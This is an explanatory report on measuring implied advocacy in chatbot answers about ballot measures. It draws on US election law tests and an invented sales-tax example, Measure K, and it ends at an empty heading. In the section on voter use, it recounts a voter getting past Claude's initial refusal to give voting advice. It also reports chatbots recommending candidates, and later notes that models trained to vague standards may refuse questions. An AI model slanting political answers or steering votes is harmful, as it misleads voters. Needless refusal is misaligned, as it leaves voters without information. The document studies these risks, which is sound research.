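# Measuring implied advocacy when AI models answer questions about ballot measures

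## Ballot measures and the questions voters ask chatbots

A ballot measure is a proposed law or policy that citizens vote on directly, usually by marking yes or no. Some measures come from a legislature or a local council. Others are initiatives, which citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures, or referendums, in which voters decide whether a law the legislature has passed should stand. Voters have long learned about measures from newspapers, campaign mail and election office booklets, and some now ask an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A chatbot's answer may contain implied advocacy, which means that it favours one side without openly telling people how to vote. It can do this through its wording, the order of its points or the doubts it attaches to them.

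### The official text

California's November 2026 ballot had fourteen statewide measures, which the state calls propositions, numbered 1 to 5 and 37 to 45. *General Election* (Johnson, 2026), a memorandum to county election officials, supplied the ballot wording for all of them.

California's Attorney General writes the title and summary of a proposition. Section 9051 of the California Elections Code (2023) limits this text to 100 words, plus a summary of the fiscal effect estimated by the Legislative Analyst, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. The wording must be "true and impartial", and it may not argue for or against the measure or be likely to create prejudice either way. The Attorney General must also invite and consider public comment. Because the Attorney General is an elected politician with a party, California in effect relies on rules to keep a partisan's description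 impartial. The ballot itself carries only a condensed version of at most 75 words, followed by lists of supporters and opponents, limited to 125 characters for each side.

Local measures follow a similar pattern. Section 13119 of the California Elections Code (2025) requires a question that begins "Shall the measure" and ends "be adopted?", with a description in between. If the measure imposes or raises a tax, the description must include the yearly revenue, the rate and the duration. A 2022 Colusa County ballot question, reproduced by the California State Association of Counties, asked whether the county should collect a sales tax of half of one percent for emergency medical transport, raising about $2.4 million a year. The question included the rate, purpose and revenue but not the duration, which shows how easily a short description can omit a fact that some voters would want.

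An official voter guide, the booklet a government sends to voters, gives the subject more space. It contains a summary of each measure, often an impartial analysis, and arguments for and against. The California Secretary of State (2026) mails one to every voting household and opens the text to public review before the election. Government lawyers write the analysis of many local measures. For a measure in a local district, Section 9313 of the California Elections Code requires the county counsel to write an analysis explaining how the measure would change existing law and how it would operate. The analysis is printed before the arguments, whose authors are openly partisan. In June 2026, *Secretary of State Shirley N. Weber, Ph.D., Assigns Numbers to November Ballot* (2026) invited Californians to submit arguments for the state guide.

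Voters rely on these texts because ballot measures don't carry party labels, the cue voters use most in many other contests. In a partisan race, a voter who knows only a candidate's party can still make a reasonable guess about what the candidate would do. For ballot measures, California's Section 9051 even keeps political parties, and anyone representing one, off the ballot's lists of supporters and opponents. Voters can look up endorsements from a party or a civic group, such as the League of Women Voters of California's *Ballot Recommendations* (2026), but doing so for fourteen state measures plus the local ones takes effort. Those who skip it have little to go on besides the wording, so whoever supplies the wording has some influence over the vote.

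### How voters used chatbots in 2026

About half of American adults (49%) had used a chatbot by June 2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew figures reported in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). About a quarter used one daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 8% of adults used one for information about the 2026 election, according to a Pew survey of 5,273 people between October 12 and 18, reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

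That 8% amounts to 15% of chatbot users. Of those who used chatbots for election information, 76% wanted candidates' positions on issues and 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, according to a news summary of the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Forty percent, or roughly 3% of all adults, sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. These breakdowns are based on 427 respondents and have a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points. The summary lists no purpose specific to ballot measures, so the number of people who asked a chatbot about a proposition can only be guessed.

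The 8% probably understates how many voters read AI-written text about the election. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai (2026), reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters. Fifteen percent thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 62% expected to use Google Search, which often places an AI-written summary above its links. Sixty percent of adults say they read such summaries, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). A voter who searches for a proposition by number may get a chatbot-like answer without choosing to use a chatbot.

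Reporters found voters who used chatbots for much more than looking things up. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), first published in the New York Times, describes Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat who photographed her Los Angeles County ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first gave no recommendation. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude linked to voter guides and described each race, and in the mayoral race, where she wanted to stop the Republican, it advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT in West Virginia. ChatGPT first replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose.

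Both were choosing among candidates, and reports of voters asking chatbots about measures are more limited. Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) cites California's fourteen propositions as a reason voters there turn to chatbots, and its correspondent David Brancaccio tried three chatbots on his own ballot.

### Three kinds of question

A voter can ask a chatbot what a measure does, what people argue for and against it, or how to vote on it. Official sources describe the measure in the title, summary and impartial analysis, and present each side's case separately in signed arguments. The state gives no advice on how to vote, but parties, newspapers and civic groups do, under their own names. A chatbot can answer all three questions in one window and in the same even tone, without a change of author or page to show the reader where description stops and argument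 starts.

A request for advice on how to vote invites express advocacy, meaning words that openly tell people how to vote, such as "vote no on Measure K". Chatbot makers try to prevent such answers, at least when users don't press for them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says publicly that it monitors bias to keep the chatbot's responses politically neutral, according to NPR. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wants users to get balanced responses that help them reach their own conclusions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. These safeguards are easy to get past, as Taylor's second request showed, and McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates just before the election. But explicit recommendations are at least easy to detect, because readers recognize them and researchers can search answers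 for phrases such as "vote yes".

When a voter asks about a measure's effects or the arguments about it, "Vote yes" would not answer the question, so a reply that favours a side will almost always do so by implication. Proposition 39, a voter identification measure on the 2026 ballot, shows how little the express words may add. According to the official title published by the California Secretary of State, the measure "establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements". Democrats Abroad's *California Propositions* (2026) opens its recommendation with "Vote NO", then plainly describes the requirement for government-issued identification when voting in person and a personal ID number on mail ballots. It objects that the measure leaves open which documents qualify, and that the resulting confusion and barriers would fall hardest on voters of colour, young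 voters and voters with disabilities. Without "Vote NO", the paragraph as a whole would still count against the measure, although its first sentence only describes the requirement. A chatbot asked simply to explain Proposition 39 could give that shortened paragraph as its reply. Whether the explanation would be biased depends on whether its claims are true and on what else a fair account would have included.

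### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous quantity of text. It produces an answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The process repeats with the new token added to the text so far, so early picks affect later ones. If the opening sentence happens to contain "tax burden" instead of "funding", the rest of the answer tends to fit that wording.

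The same question can get different answers, even a minute apart, so a single answer is weak evidence of how a chatbot usually responds. Suppose three in ten of its answers about a measure lean towards yes and the rest are balanced. Someone who asks once has a 70% chance of seeing no lean, and someone who asks five times still has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵).

Answers also vary for reasons other than randomness. Earlier turns of the conversation are part of the model's input, so a voter who has mentioned her politics may get a different explanation from one who has not. The company running the chatbot usually also adds a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions placed before the user's words and often hidden from the user. These instructions might require both sides of any political question, a friendly tone, or a maximum length. Two products built on the same model can therefore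 describe the same measure differently.

When a chatbot uses web search, the software runs a query and adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. This helps with local measures that appeared after the model's training ended, but it also makes the answer depend on what is online. The political scientist Yamil Velez said in a Philadelphia Inquirer story that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have begun to publish material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. When one side of a ballot measure has much more money than the other, it could gain an advantage in the same ways. Companies also change their products without notice. While States United was auditing answers to practical voting questions in early 2026, Google's AI began to return only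 lists of links for election queries, went back to written summaries on some days, and then dropped the summaries again.

### Measure K, and three things to measure

An invented example, Measure K, helps specify what to look for in an answer. It is a half-cent county sales tax that would last ten years and raise $60 million a year for buses. The official analysis puts the cost to a typical household at about $110 a year (half a cent per dollar on $22,000 of taxable purchases). Supporters promise more frequent buses. Opponents object that the tax falls more heavily on poorer households and that the bus agency has unspent reserves.

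A voter asks a chatbot what Measure K does, and the answer describes the more frequent buses in two warm sentences, gives the $110, and leaves out the reserves. This answer has a slant, which means that the text is one-sided. Readers can look for slant in the text alone, without knowing anything about the model that wrote it or the person who read it. But they need some idea of what an even-handed answer would have contained, and people who disagree about Measure K may well disagree about that too.

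A researcher might instead tell the model to answer only yes or no when asked whether Measure K should pass. If it picks yes in 80 of 100 trials, that is evidence of its stance, the side a model picks when it is forced to choose. Stance may sometimes cause slant, but a model that picks yes in this test can still write a careful, fair description when a voter asks for one, just as a county lawyer with firm views on bus service can write a fair analysis. Conversely, a model that splits evenly on the forced choice may write a slanted answer because the yes campaign had a better website for it to draw on.

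Persuasive effect is the change in readers' opinions or votes that an answer causes, compared with a control group. Measuring it requires an experiment, because it cannot be determined from the text or the model alone. Researchers randomly assign voters to read either the answer or something else, then compare how the groups would vote. Experiments such as the one with BallotBot, a chatbot for questions about ballot measures, work this way. If 52% of those who read the answer favour Measure K, compared with 48% of those who did not, the estimated effect is four percentage points towards yes, subject to sampling error.

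A slanted answer may have no effect, since readers can spot the slant or may have already made up their minds, while an even answer may have a large effect. For example, a voter who assumed Measure K would cost her $500 a year and learns that the figure is nearer $110 has a good reason to move towards yes, without having been misled. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer for the same story that he thinks the models persuade because they come up with facts or factual claims and explain things clearly. If he is right, a shift in votes does not by itself show that an answer was slanted. The choice of control group therefore matters. If the control group read nothing about Measure K, the four points would mix the effect of learning the facts with the effect of how the chatbot presented them. A control group that read the official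 analysis would come closer to isolating the chatbot's own contribution.

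## How US election law separates express from implied advocacy

Since the 1970s, American courts have had to distinguish express advocacy, which asks for a vote, from messages that discuss a subject. The distinction affected, among other things, who could pay for an advertisement and who had to report the cost. Courts called everything short of express advocacy "issue advocacy", which included both sincere discussion and implied advocacy. The federal tests all concern candidates, and states have their own rules for ballot measures, so applying them to Measure K is only an analogy. The federal tests are still useful to anyone designing a test for chatbot answers, because judges wrote them down, applied them to real messages and argued about where they failed.

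### The list of words

In the mid-1970s, the Federal Election Campaign Act barred a person or group from spending more than $1,000 a year "relative to a clearly identified candidate". A quarter-page advertisement in a major newspaper could be a criminal offence under this limit. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court found "relative to" too vague for a law with criminal penalties and read the limit as covering only spending on messages that "in express terms advocate the election or defeat" of an identifiable candidate.

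Footnote 52 of the opinion gave examples, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later listed in *Federal Election Commission v. Harvey Furgatch* (1987). The phrases in a candidate's favour were "vote for", "elect", "support", "cast your ballot for" and "Smith for Congress". Those against were "vote against", "defeat" and "reject". Lawyers came to call them the magic words. The Supreme Court narrowed the spending limit to this kind of language but still struck it down, partly because anyone who wanted to buy influence could easily avoid such language. The Court kept the narrow definition for the rules on reporting expenditures.

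Ten years later, in *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986), the Supreme Court applied the express advocacy test to a flyer. Massachusetts Citizens for Life, an anti-abortion group, had printed more than 100,000 copies of a "Special Edition" in September 1978, headed "Everything you need to know to vote pro-life". The flyer listed some 400 primary candidates and marked each "y" or "n" on three issues. It carried photographs of only 13 candidates, none of whom had an "n". It also included a disclaimer that it did "not represent an endorsement of any particular candidate". The Court held that the flyer was still express advocacy because it provided "in effect, an explicit directive" to vote for the named candidates, even though it was "marginally less direct" than "Vote for Smith". The group won anyway because the Court found the ban on corporate election spending unconstitutional as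 applied to a nonprofit of this kind.

The disclaimer did not help the group, and a similar one should not help a chatbot. A chatbot that ends its answer with "I don't take sides on ballot measures" may still have favored one side earlier in the answer.

### Reading the message as a whole

Harvey Furgatch's full-page advertisement in the New York Times, published a week before the 1980 presidential election, contained none of the listed phrases. Under the heading "Don't let him do it", Furgatch accused President Jimmy Carter of divisive campaigning and of trying to buy whole cities and industries with public funds. He warned of four more years of "incoherencies, ineptness and illusion", and closed by repeating the heading. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the spending laws, sued Furgatch for failing to report the cost. Furgatch replied that "it" meant Carter's conduct,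 not his re-election, and that nobody would be debating the message's meaning if it were express. The trial court accepted his reading.

The Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that a message needs no particular words to be express advocacy. Read as a whole, "and with limited reference to external events", it must be "susceptible of no other reasonable interpretation" than "an exhortation to vote for or against a specific candidate". The court divided this standard into three parts:

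1. The message must be unmistakable, "suggestive of only one plausible meaning".
2. It must present "a clear plea for action", which leaves out speech that is "merely informative".
3. The action must be clear. If "reasonable minds could differ" over whether the message encourages a vote or some other step, it is not express advocacy.

Furgatch's advertisement met all three criteria. "Don't let him" is a command, and a week before an election, readers could obey it only by voting against Carter. Other judges were more reluctant to rely on inference. The Fourth Circuit, another appeals court, upheld a ruling by a trial judge who had refused to examine the "meaning behind the images" in a television commercial about the 1992 presidential election.

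The FEC's own definition, section 100.22 of its rules, has a paragraph for each approach. Paragraph (a), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Expressly advocating* (2011), covers any communication that uses phrases such as "vote for the President" or "Smith for Congress". It also covers slogans such as "Nixon's the One", and "vote Pro-Life" when accompanied by a list of candidates described as pro-life, much as in the Massachusetts flyer. Paragraph (b) covers a message that "could only be interpreted by a reasonable person as containing advocacy" of a candidate's election or defeat. The electoral portion must be "unmistakable, unambiguous, and suggestive of only one meaning", and reasonable minds must agree that the message encourages electing or defeating someone and not "some other kind of action". Paragraph (b) is close to the Furgatch standard but does not separately require a plea. The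 definition was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026.

A different rule in the Code of Federal Regulations is worded much more broadly. For certain public communications that name a federal candidate, the test is only whether the message "promotes or supports, or attacks or opposes" a candidate, whether or not it expressly advocates a vote.

### From word lists to reasonable readings

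In *McConnell v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2003), the Supreme Court majority noted that just 4% of candidates' advertisements in the 1998 election cycle, and 5% in 2000, had used the magic words. Candidates were free to use the words in their own advertisements, so fear of the law cannot explain why they rarely did. A political consultant, Douglas Bailey, testified that the most effective advertising "leads the viewer to his or her own conclusion". The Court called the magic-words requirement "functionally meaningless". It saw little difference between urging people to "vote against Jane Doe" and condemning Doe's record before asking viewers to call her. As a real example, it cited a 1996 advertisement that accused Bill Yellowtail, a candidate for Congress in Montana, of hitting his wife and missing child support payments, then ended, "Call Bill Yellowtail. Tell him to support family values."

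The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 barred companies and unions from using their general funds for broadcasts that named a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. In McConnell, the Supreme Court upheld this ban on its face. It reasoned that the grounds for regulating express advocacy applied equally to advertisements that were its "functional equivalent", meaning those "intended to influence the voters' decisions and have that effect".

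This phrase seemed to set a test of intent and effect, and four years later the Court had to decide whether it did, in *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life, Inc.* (2007). The case concerned three advertisements about senators who were blocking votes on judicial nominees. One opens at a wedding, where the bride's father delays giving her away to offer tips on hanging drywall. A voice-over then complains of delay in Washington and tells listeners to "Contact Senators Feingold and Kohl and tell them to oppose the filibuster." Russ Feingold was running for re-election, and the group behind the advertisements openly opposed him in its other work.

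Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the controlling opinion. Only Justice Samuel Alito joined the part that set the test, but three more justices supported the result on broader grounds. Under the test, an advertisement is the functional equivalent of express advocacy only if it is "susceptible of no reasonable interpretation other than as an appeal to vote for ...". The three advertisements clearly did not meet that definition. They took a position on a legislative issue and asked people to contact officials about it, without mentioning an election, a party or anyone's fitness for office. The Court held that the 2002 law could not constitutionally apply to them.

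Roberts refused to judge the advertisements by the group's intent, mostly for practical reasons. Under an intent test, any group could face a trial over its motives, even if its advertisement plainly dealt with a pending issue. Two groups could broadcast identical advertisements, and only one would have committed a crime. Investigating motive is itself a burden. In this case, the group had to hand over internal documents, and five of its officers and advisers had to testify. Roberts also rejected a test based on the advertisements' effect, which would leave a speaker "wholly at the mercy of the varied understanding of his hearers", as the Court had put it in Buckley, quoting an older case. Such a test would also need expert evidence that might not predict votes correctly.

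The justices disagreed about how much listeners would infer beyond the advertisements' words. In dissent, Justice David Souter thought that anyone who heard the advertisements would know they meant "vote against Feingold". Roberts answered that nobody could tell from them which side Feingold was on, and cited a survey in which 85% of respondents could not name a single House candidate in their own district. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the new test was too vague. Roberts replied that it gave the speaker the benefit of every doubt and applied only to broadcasts that already met the law's precise criteria.

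In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court applied the Wisconsin Right to Life test to *Hillary: The Movie*, a highly critical film about Hillary Clinton, who was then seeking the presidency. The group that made the film wanted to offer it through video on demand shortly before the 2008 primaries but feared civil and criminal penalties, according to the FEC. A lower court had found that the film took a position on Clinton's character, qualifications and fitness for office, not on legislative issues, according to the Congressional Research Service. In its opinion, the Supreme Court agreed that the law covered the film under the test, because viewers could reasonably take it only as an appeal to vote against her. The Court then struck down the ban on corporate and union spending itself by five votes to four, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Citizens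 United v. Federal Election Commission*.

### Text, intent and effect

These opinions contain three possible standards for deciding whether a message is advocacy, based on its text, its speaker's intent, or its effect on the audience. A researcher studying a chatbot would have to do different work under each standard.

A researcher who uses a text standard measures slant, and needs only the answers and a written rule for judging them. The rule may be a list of phrases, which a computer can check for, or a question about how an answer can reasonably be read, which requires human readers or an AI grader (a language model that scores answers by written instructions). If the rule requires judgement, the researcher should have several graders score the same answers separately and report how often they agree.

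An intent standard would require the researcher to define a model's intent. Lawyers could question the Wisconsin group's director under oath, but no equivalent testimony exists for a model. The closest evidence is the system prompt, the company's training records, and the stance the model takes when forced to choose. Outsiders rarely see the first two, and stance is a poor guide to how a model writes. Roberts's point about identical advertisements also applies. If two chatbots produce the same paragraph about Measure K, and only one had instructions to favour the tax, the instructions matter for assigning blame, but a voter gets the same slant from either.

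An effect standard measures how much an answer persuades readers, so it requires an experiment. The result applies to particular readers at a particular time, which is what Roberts disliked about the standard. The same answer could persuade voters who had never heard of Measure K but not bus riders. An accurate, even-handed answer could also fail the standard by persuading readers.

The standards are easy to mix up. Two studies that were important in McConnell had students sort advertisements by whether the purpose seemed to be to inform people about an issue or to build support or opposition for a candidate. Defenders of the 2002 law cited the results as evidence of the advertisements' "purpose or effect". But the students recorded their own impressions of the text, not what the sponsors intended or how the advertisements affected voters. As the Supreme Court noted in 2007, one trial judge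 thought the studies were flawed. Another found them generally credible but was troubled that supervisors had later changed some of the students' codes. Anyone who asks graders whether a chatbot answer "is trying to persuade" will collect the same kind of impression, and should keep the original scores in case any are later changed.

### Four answers about Measure K

The table applies the text standards to four invented answers to a voter's question about Measure K, the half-cent sales tax for buses. "Vote yes" replaces the listed phrases about candidates.

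| Answer | Does it use a listed phrase? | Is an appeal to vote its only reasonable reading? | Does it openly promote or oppose the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Measure K would bring more frequent buses for about $110 a year per household. Vote yes on Measure K." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Our buses have failed riders for years. On election day, Measure K gives you the chance to fix them. Don't waste it." | No | Yes | Yes |
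| "Measure K would finally give riders the frequent buses they deserve, for about 30 cents a day per household." | No | No | Yes |
| "Measure K is a half-cent sales tax that would raise $60 million a year for buses. Supporters say buses would run more often, although that depends on hiring enough drivers, and such plans often slip. Opponents say the tax falls more heavily on poorer households and that the bus agency has unspent reserves." | No | No | No |

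The answer ending "Don't waste it" works as Furgatch's advertisement did. It urges a yes vote, not just turnout, because it implies that voting no would waste the chance. The Furgatch standard, paragraph (b) of the FEC rule and the Wisconsin Right to Life test would all cover it. They would not cover the line about buses that riders "deserve", because it contains no plea and doesn't mention an election. Only the wider wording, "promotes or supports, or attacks or opposes", covers that line.

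The answer with arguments from both sides passes every test. Suppose the agency has already committed its reserves to replacing old buses. The opponents' point then needs a qualification as much as the supporters' promise does, but only the promise gets one. The answer therefore leans towards no, but a reader would have to know that the reserves are committed to notice. Every sentence can be true. The answer contains no plea and reads naturally as a summary of the arguments. Reading the message as a whole, as the Ninth Circuit recommended, doesn't help much, because the slant comes from a missing sentence. A crude search for the listed word "support" would flag the answer, but only because of the harmless word "Supporters".

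The analogy with candidates is weakest here. The Wisconsin advertisements could be read as something other than election advocacy because listeners could lobby a senator about a bill. That reading is less plausible for messages about Measure K, since the voters themselves decide whether it becomes law. But a chatbot's message can almost always be read as simply answering a question. A test that permits any message with a reasonable alternative reading will therefore permit nearly every chatbot explanation of a ballot measure, slanted or not.

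### Whether the legal arguments carry over

Judges had good reason to keep the tests narrow, because speakers who can't tell in advance which words are illegal are safer saying less. In Buckley the Supreme Court quoted a 1945 warning that an uncertain line "compels the speaker to hedge and trim". The counterargument is that a narrow test invites evasion. The Ninth Circuit thought a magic words test would end up "eviscerating" the campaign law, since spenders could convey the same message without those words.

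The argument from vagueness depends mostly on punishment, so it is weaker when a researcher is only scoring a model. Nobody is taken to court over a wrong score, so the researcher has no reason to settle every doubtful case in the chatbot's favour. Scores can also show degrees of advocacy, unlike a verdict. If a government fined companies for low scores, the constitutional objection would apply in full. Even without fines, graders will disagree if the standard is vague, and a company that trains its model to meet that standard may teach it to refuse questions or bury plain facts in qualifications, so voters would learn less.

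A company can evade a phrase-based test of its AI model in almost the same way political advertisers evade one in election law, even without meaning to. If it trains the model to stop saying "vote yes", the model would pass the test, but its answers could still favor one side as much as before.

A broad test can treat subtlety as evidence of advocacy, a problem Roberts identified in 2007. The FEC's expert had argued that the Wisconsin advertisements were especially effective electioneering because they were subtle. Roberts called this a "heads I win, tails you lose" approach, since an advertisement became more suspect the less it looked like advocacy. A researcher who treats an even tone as a sign of hidden slant makes the same mistake, because no answer could then count as free of slant. To avoid this, the researcher has to say beforehand what an even answer would contain and what result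 would count as no slant.

A judge has to decide about one advertisement at a time, but a researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times. Suppose 70 of the answers about Measure K qualify only the supporters' claim and 10 qualify only the opponents'. None of the hundred would count as the functional equivalent of express advocacy under the Wisconsin Right to Life test. But if both claims need qualifying equally, the 70 to 10 split is good evidence that the answers lean towards no.

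## Legal tests written for ballot measures and for neutral information

The federal tests for candidate advertisements apply to Measure K only by analogy, but other American laws deal with ballot measures directly. They cover when a campaign must disclose its spending, whether a city may mail a leaflet about a tax, and whether a charity's radio advertisement counts as lobbying. The rules for cities and charities are more useful for studying chatbots, because judges and officials applying them have had to work out how these organizations can inform voters without campaigning.

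### Why courts treat measures differently from candidates

American courts have distinguished ballot measures from candidate elections since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* in 1978, because a winning candidate can repay supporters with favours and a ballot measure can't. Massachusetts had barred business corporations from spending money to influence "any question submitted to the voters" unless the question materially affected their property or assets, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case. Several banks and companies wanted to oppose a proposed graduated income tax. The Court struck down the law, reasoning that the risk of corruption in candidate elections "is not present in a popular vote on a public issue". In a footnote reproduced by the FEC, the Court added that a corporation's right to speak on public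 issues implied no comparable right to take part in campaigns for office.

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not ban anonymous leaflets like Margaret McIntyre's. She had handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name.

Rules that require groups to disclose their spending have survived more often than bans. In *California Pro-Life Council v. Getman* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that a state may require disclosure from groups that expressly advocate for or against a measure. It reasoned that voters deciding on a measure act as legislators and need to know who is lobbying them. The same court went further in *Human Life of Washington v. Brumsickle* (2010). Human Life wanted to speak against assisted suicide without reporting its spending while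 an initiative to legalise the practice was on Washington's ballot. When an issue is itself on the ballot, discussing it is hard to separate from influencing the vote. The court upheld the state's disclosure law, even though the law also covered messages that stopped short of express advocacy.

California's disclosure rules define express advocacy for ballot measures as well as candidates. As quoted in the Supreme Court of California's *Vargas v. City of Salinas* (2009), the state's regulation covered a message that uses words such as "vote for" or "reject", or that refers to a clearly identified measure and, "taken as whole, unambiguously urges a particular result in an election". According to *California Expands Its Regulation of Express Advocacy in New Rulemaking*, from the law firm Wiley, state regulators later amended the definition to cover messages sent within 60 days of an election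 that have no reasonable interpretation except as an appeal to vote for or against a candidate or measure. The examples included "Only Nancy Brown can clean out City Hall" and "Joe Green will earn your trust".

This is almost the same standard that the U.S. Supreme Court adopted for candidate advertisements in 2007, and it would likewise miss nearly every slanted explanation from a chatbot.

### Cities that must inform without campaigning

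A city that puts a tax on the ballot usually wants it to pass, but the city's money comes from residents on both sides. California's leading case on this problem is *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), which the Supreme Court of California discussed at length in *Vargas*. The director of the state parks department had allegedly spent more than $5,000 of public money promoting a park bond on the June 1974 ballot. The court held that a public agency may not campaign with public funds unless a law clearly authorises it, but may pay to give voters a "fair presentation" of the relevant facts.

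The court classified bumper stickers, posters and television spots as campaigning, and a fair presentation of the facts "in response to a citizen's request for information" as informing. For less clear cases, it told judges to consider the publication's "style, tenor and timing".

Two examples show how these factors work. A school district in Madera took out a full-page newspaper advertisement one day before a bond election. The district never asked for a yes vote in the advertisement, but it declared a "CLASSROOM EMERGENCY" in large type and gave reasons it needed money. California's Attorney General concluded that the district could not use public funds to pay for the advertisement. In 1982, the State Bar sent local bar associations a packet about judicial independence a month before six state Supreme Court justices faced a retention vote. The packet contained fact sheets on crime and conviction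 rates, a sample speech and a form letter for groups that might host a speaker. The court later described the material as "basically informative and factual", but found that its main purpose was to help the justices' campaign.

In Vargas, the court had to decide whether a city could avoid this inquiry just by leaving out express advocacy. Residents of Salinas had put Measure O on the November 2002 ballot to repeal a utility tax that raised about $8 million a year, 13% of the city's general fund budget. Before the election, the city council voted on which services it would cut if the measure passed. The city listed them in a one-page document, posted staff reports online and mailed residents its quarterly newsletter with articles about the cuts. Supporters of the measure sued, complaining that the city had left out their view that it could instead save money on management and employee benefits.

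A lower court had ruled for the city because none of the material expressly advocated a vote. The Supreme Court of California rejected that reasoning. It imagined the city putting up large billboards warning that a vote for Measure O would close two libraries, the city pool and six recreation centres. The billboards would not count as express advocacy, since some voters might think the facilities unnecessary. But the court thought it would "defy common sense" to say the city was not campaigning.

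The city still won. The court gave three reasons for treating its material as information:

1. The material mostly concerned past and present facts, such as the tax's share of the budget and how the council had voted.
2. It avoided "argumentative or inflammatory rhetoric" and did not urge a vote.
3. The city distributed it in its usual ways, including a regular edition of the newsletter.

These reasons are only partly about the text. The billboard and the one-page document would have told voters much the same thing, but the city made the document available only at the clerk's office and in libraries, where people had to look for it. In a concurring opinion, Justice Carlos Moreno distinguished limits on the content of a government communication from limits on how the government distributes it. A researcher who has only a chatbot's answer can apply the first kind of limit but not the second.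 A chatbot's answer also resembles the clearest example of proper information in Stanson, a reply to a citizen who asked. The form of the answer therefore counts in its favour, and the remaining question is whether it presents the facts fairly.

The court did not require the city to include the other side's case. It pointed out that a city council will obviously support a tax it puts on the ballot, and held that a government may state its opinion of a measure as long as it doesn't spend public money campaigning. Moreno also rejected the plaintiffs' proposal to limit governments to "undisputed factual information", because one unreasonable objector could then block any statement. He thought being accurate, fair and impartial meant taking an objective approach, even if people disputed the result, just as a well-reasoned judicial opinion can draw a dissent.

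California's legislature nearly banned implied advocacy by local governments. A June 2000 version of the bill at issue in Vargas covered public spending on messages that "either expressly or by implication" advocated a vote. Critics objected that almost any information about a measure's effects could seem to favour one side. The Planning and Conservation League warned that agencies would "simply do nothing" and leave voters uninformed. Legislators removed "or by implication" in August. Overly broad company rules could similarly lead chatbots to withhold information from voters.

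### Rules that require both sides

Colorado's rule is stricter about content. Section 1-45-117 of the Colorado Revised Statutes generally bars public bodies from spending money to urge a vote on a measure, but lets them issue a factual summary. The summary must include arguments for and against the measure, and may not reach a conclusion in favour of either side. The Salinas document could not have qualified because it omitted the arguments for Measure O. A researcher could check a chatbot's answer for both requirements fairly easily, but the rule sets no standard for how strong each side's arguments must be. A summary could meet the literal requirement with three good arguments for a tax and one weak argument against it.

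Oregon gives the most practical guidance. State law, ORS 260.432, forbids public employees to "promote or oppose" the adoption of a measure while on the job, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Restrictions on Political Campaigning by Public Employees* (2024). Elected officials may campaign, but may not have public employees do it for them during working hours. The Secretary of State's *Restrictions on Political Advocacy by Public Employees* (2022), a manual for staff who write about measures, explains how the state decides whether a text breaks the law. The State Library of Oregon's *Restrictions on political advocacy by public employees* (2024) records that a newer edition of the manual came out in May 2024.

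In the 2022 manual, the state's Elections Division treats a text as advocacy if it urges a vote "implicitly or explicitly". Phrases such as "The County is asking voters to approve" count, as does the heading "Why Should I Vote for Measure 99?" The division also objects to several less obvious choices of words:

- **Minimising a cost.** Staff may write that a bond "would cost" a certain amount, but not that it "would only cost" that amount. "Merely" and "less than" are also out.
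- **Assuming the result.** Staff should write "If the bond measure passes, it would", not "The bond will". The division's worry is that voters who think the result is certain may see no point in voting against it.
- **Describing one outcome.** The sentence "If the bond passes, the city would hire five new police officers" is unbalanced alone. The manual's corrected version adds that otherwise staffing would stay at its current level and taxes would not rise.
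- **Leaving out the cost.** A text about a tax or fee must include its cost to an individual taxpayer or consumer. For a bond, this usually means the cost per $1,000 of assessed property value.

According to the manual, "information that is entirely factual can still be considered advocacy", for example if it omits the cost. The City of Portland similarly warns its employees that courts consider a text's context, timing and emphasis, as well as "what is left out". Checking a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence would find no error in a statement about five new police officers, so a researcher needs a list of facts that the answer should contain.

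Oregon's rules about wording are concrete but cruder than the word "impartial" suggests. "Only" minimises a cost in "only $110 a year", but not in "the tax would last only if the county renews it", so counting the word without reading the sentence would produce false alarms. The Elections Division also doesn't check whether the material it reviews is accurate or truthful, although Oregon has a separate law against false statements. Balance and accuracy therefore need separate scores, because a carefully balanced leaflet could pass the division's review with a badly wrong estimate of the cost.

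Public agencies can submit material to the division for review before publishing it. If the division approves the material and the agency doesn't change it, the division will not investigate or fine the agency over later complaints. This kind of review would not work for a chatbot, because it writes a new text for each user.

### When explaining a measure counts as lobbying

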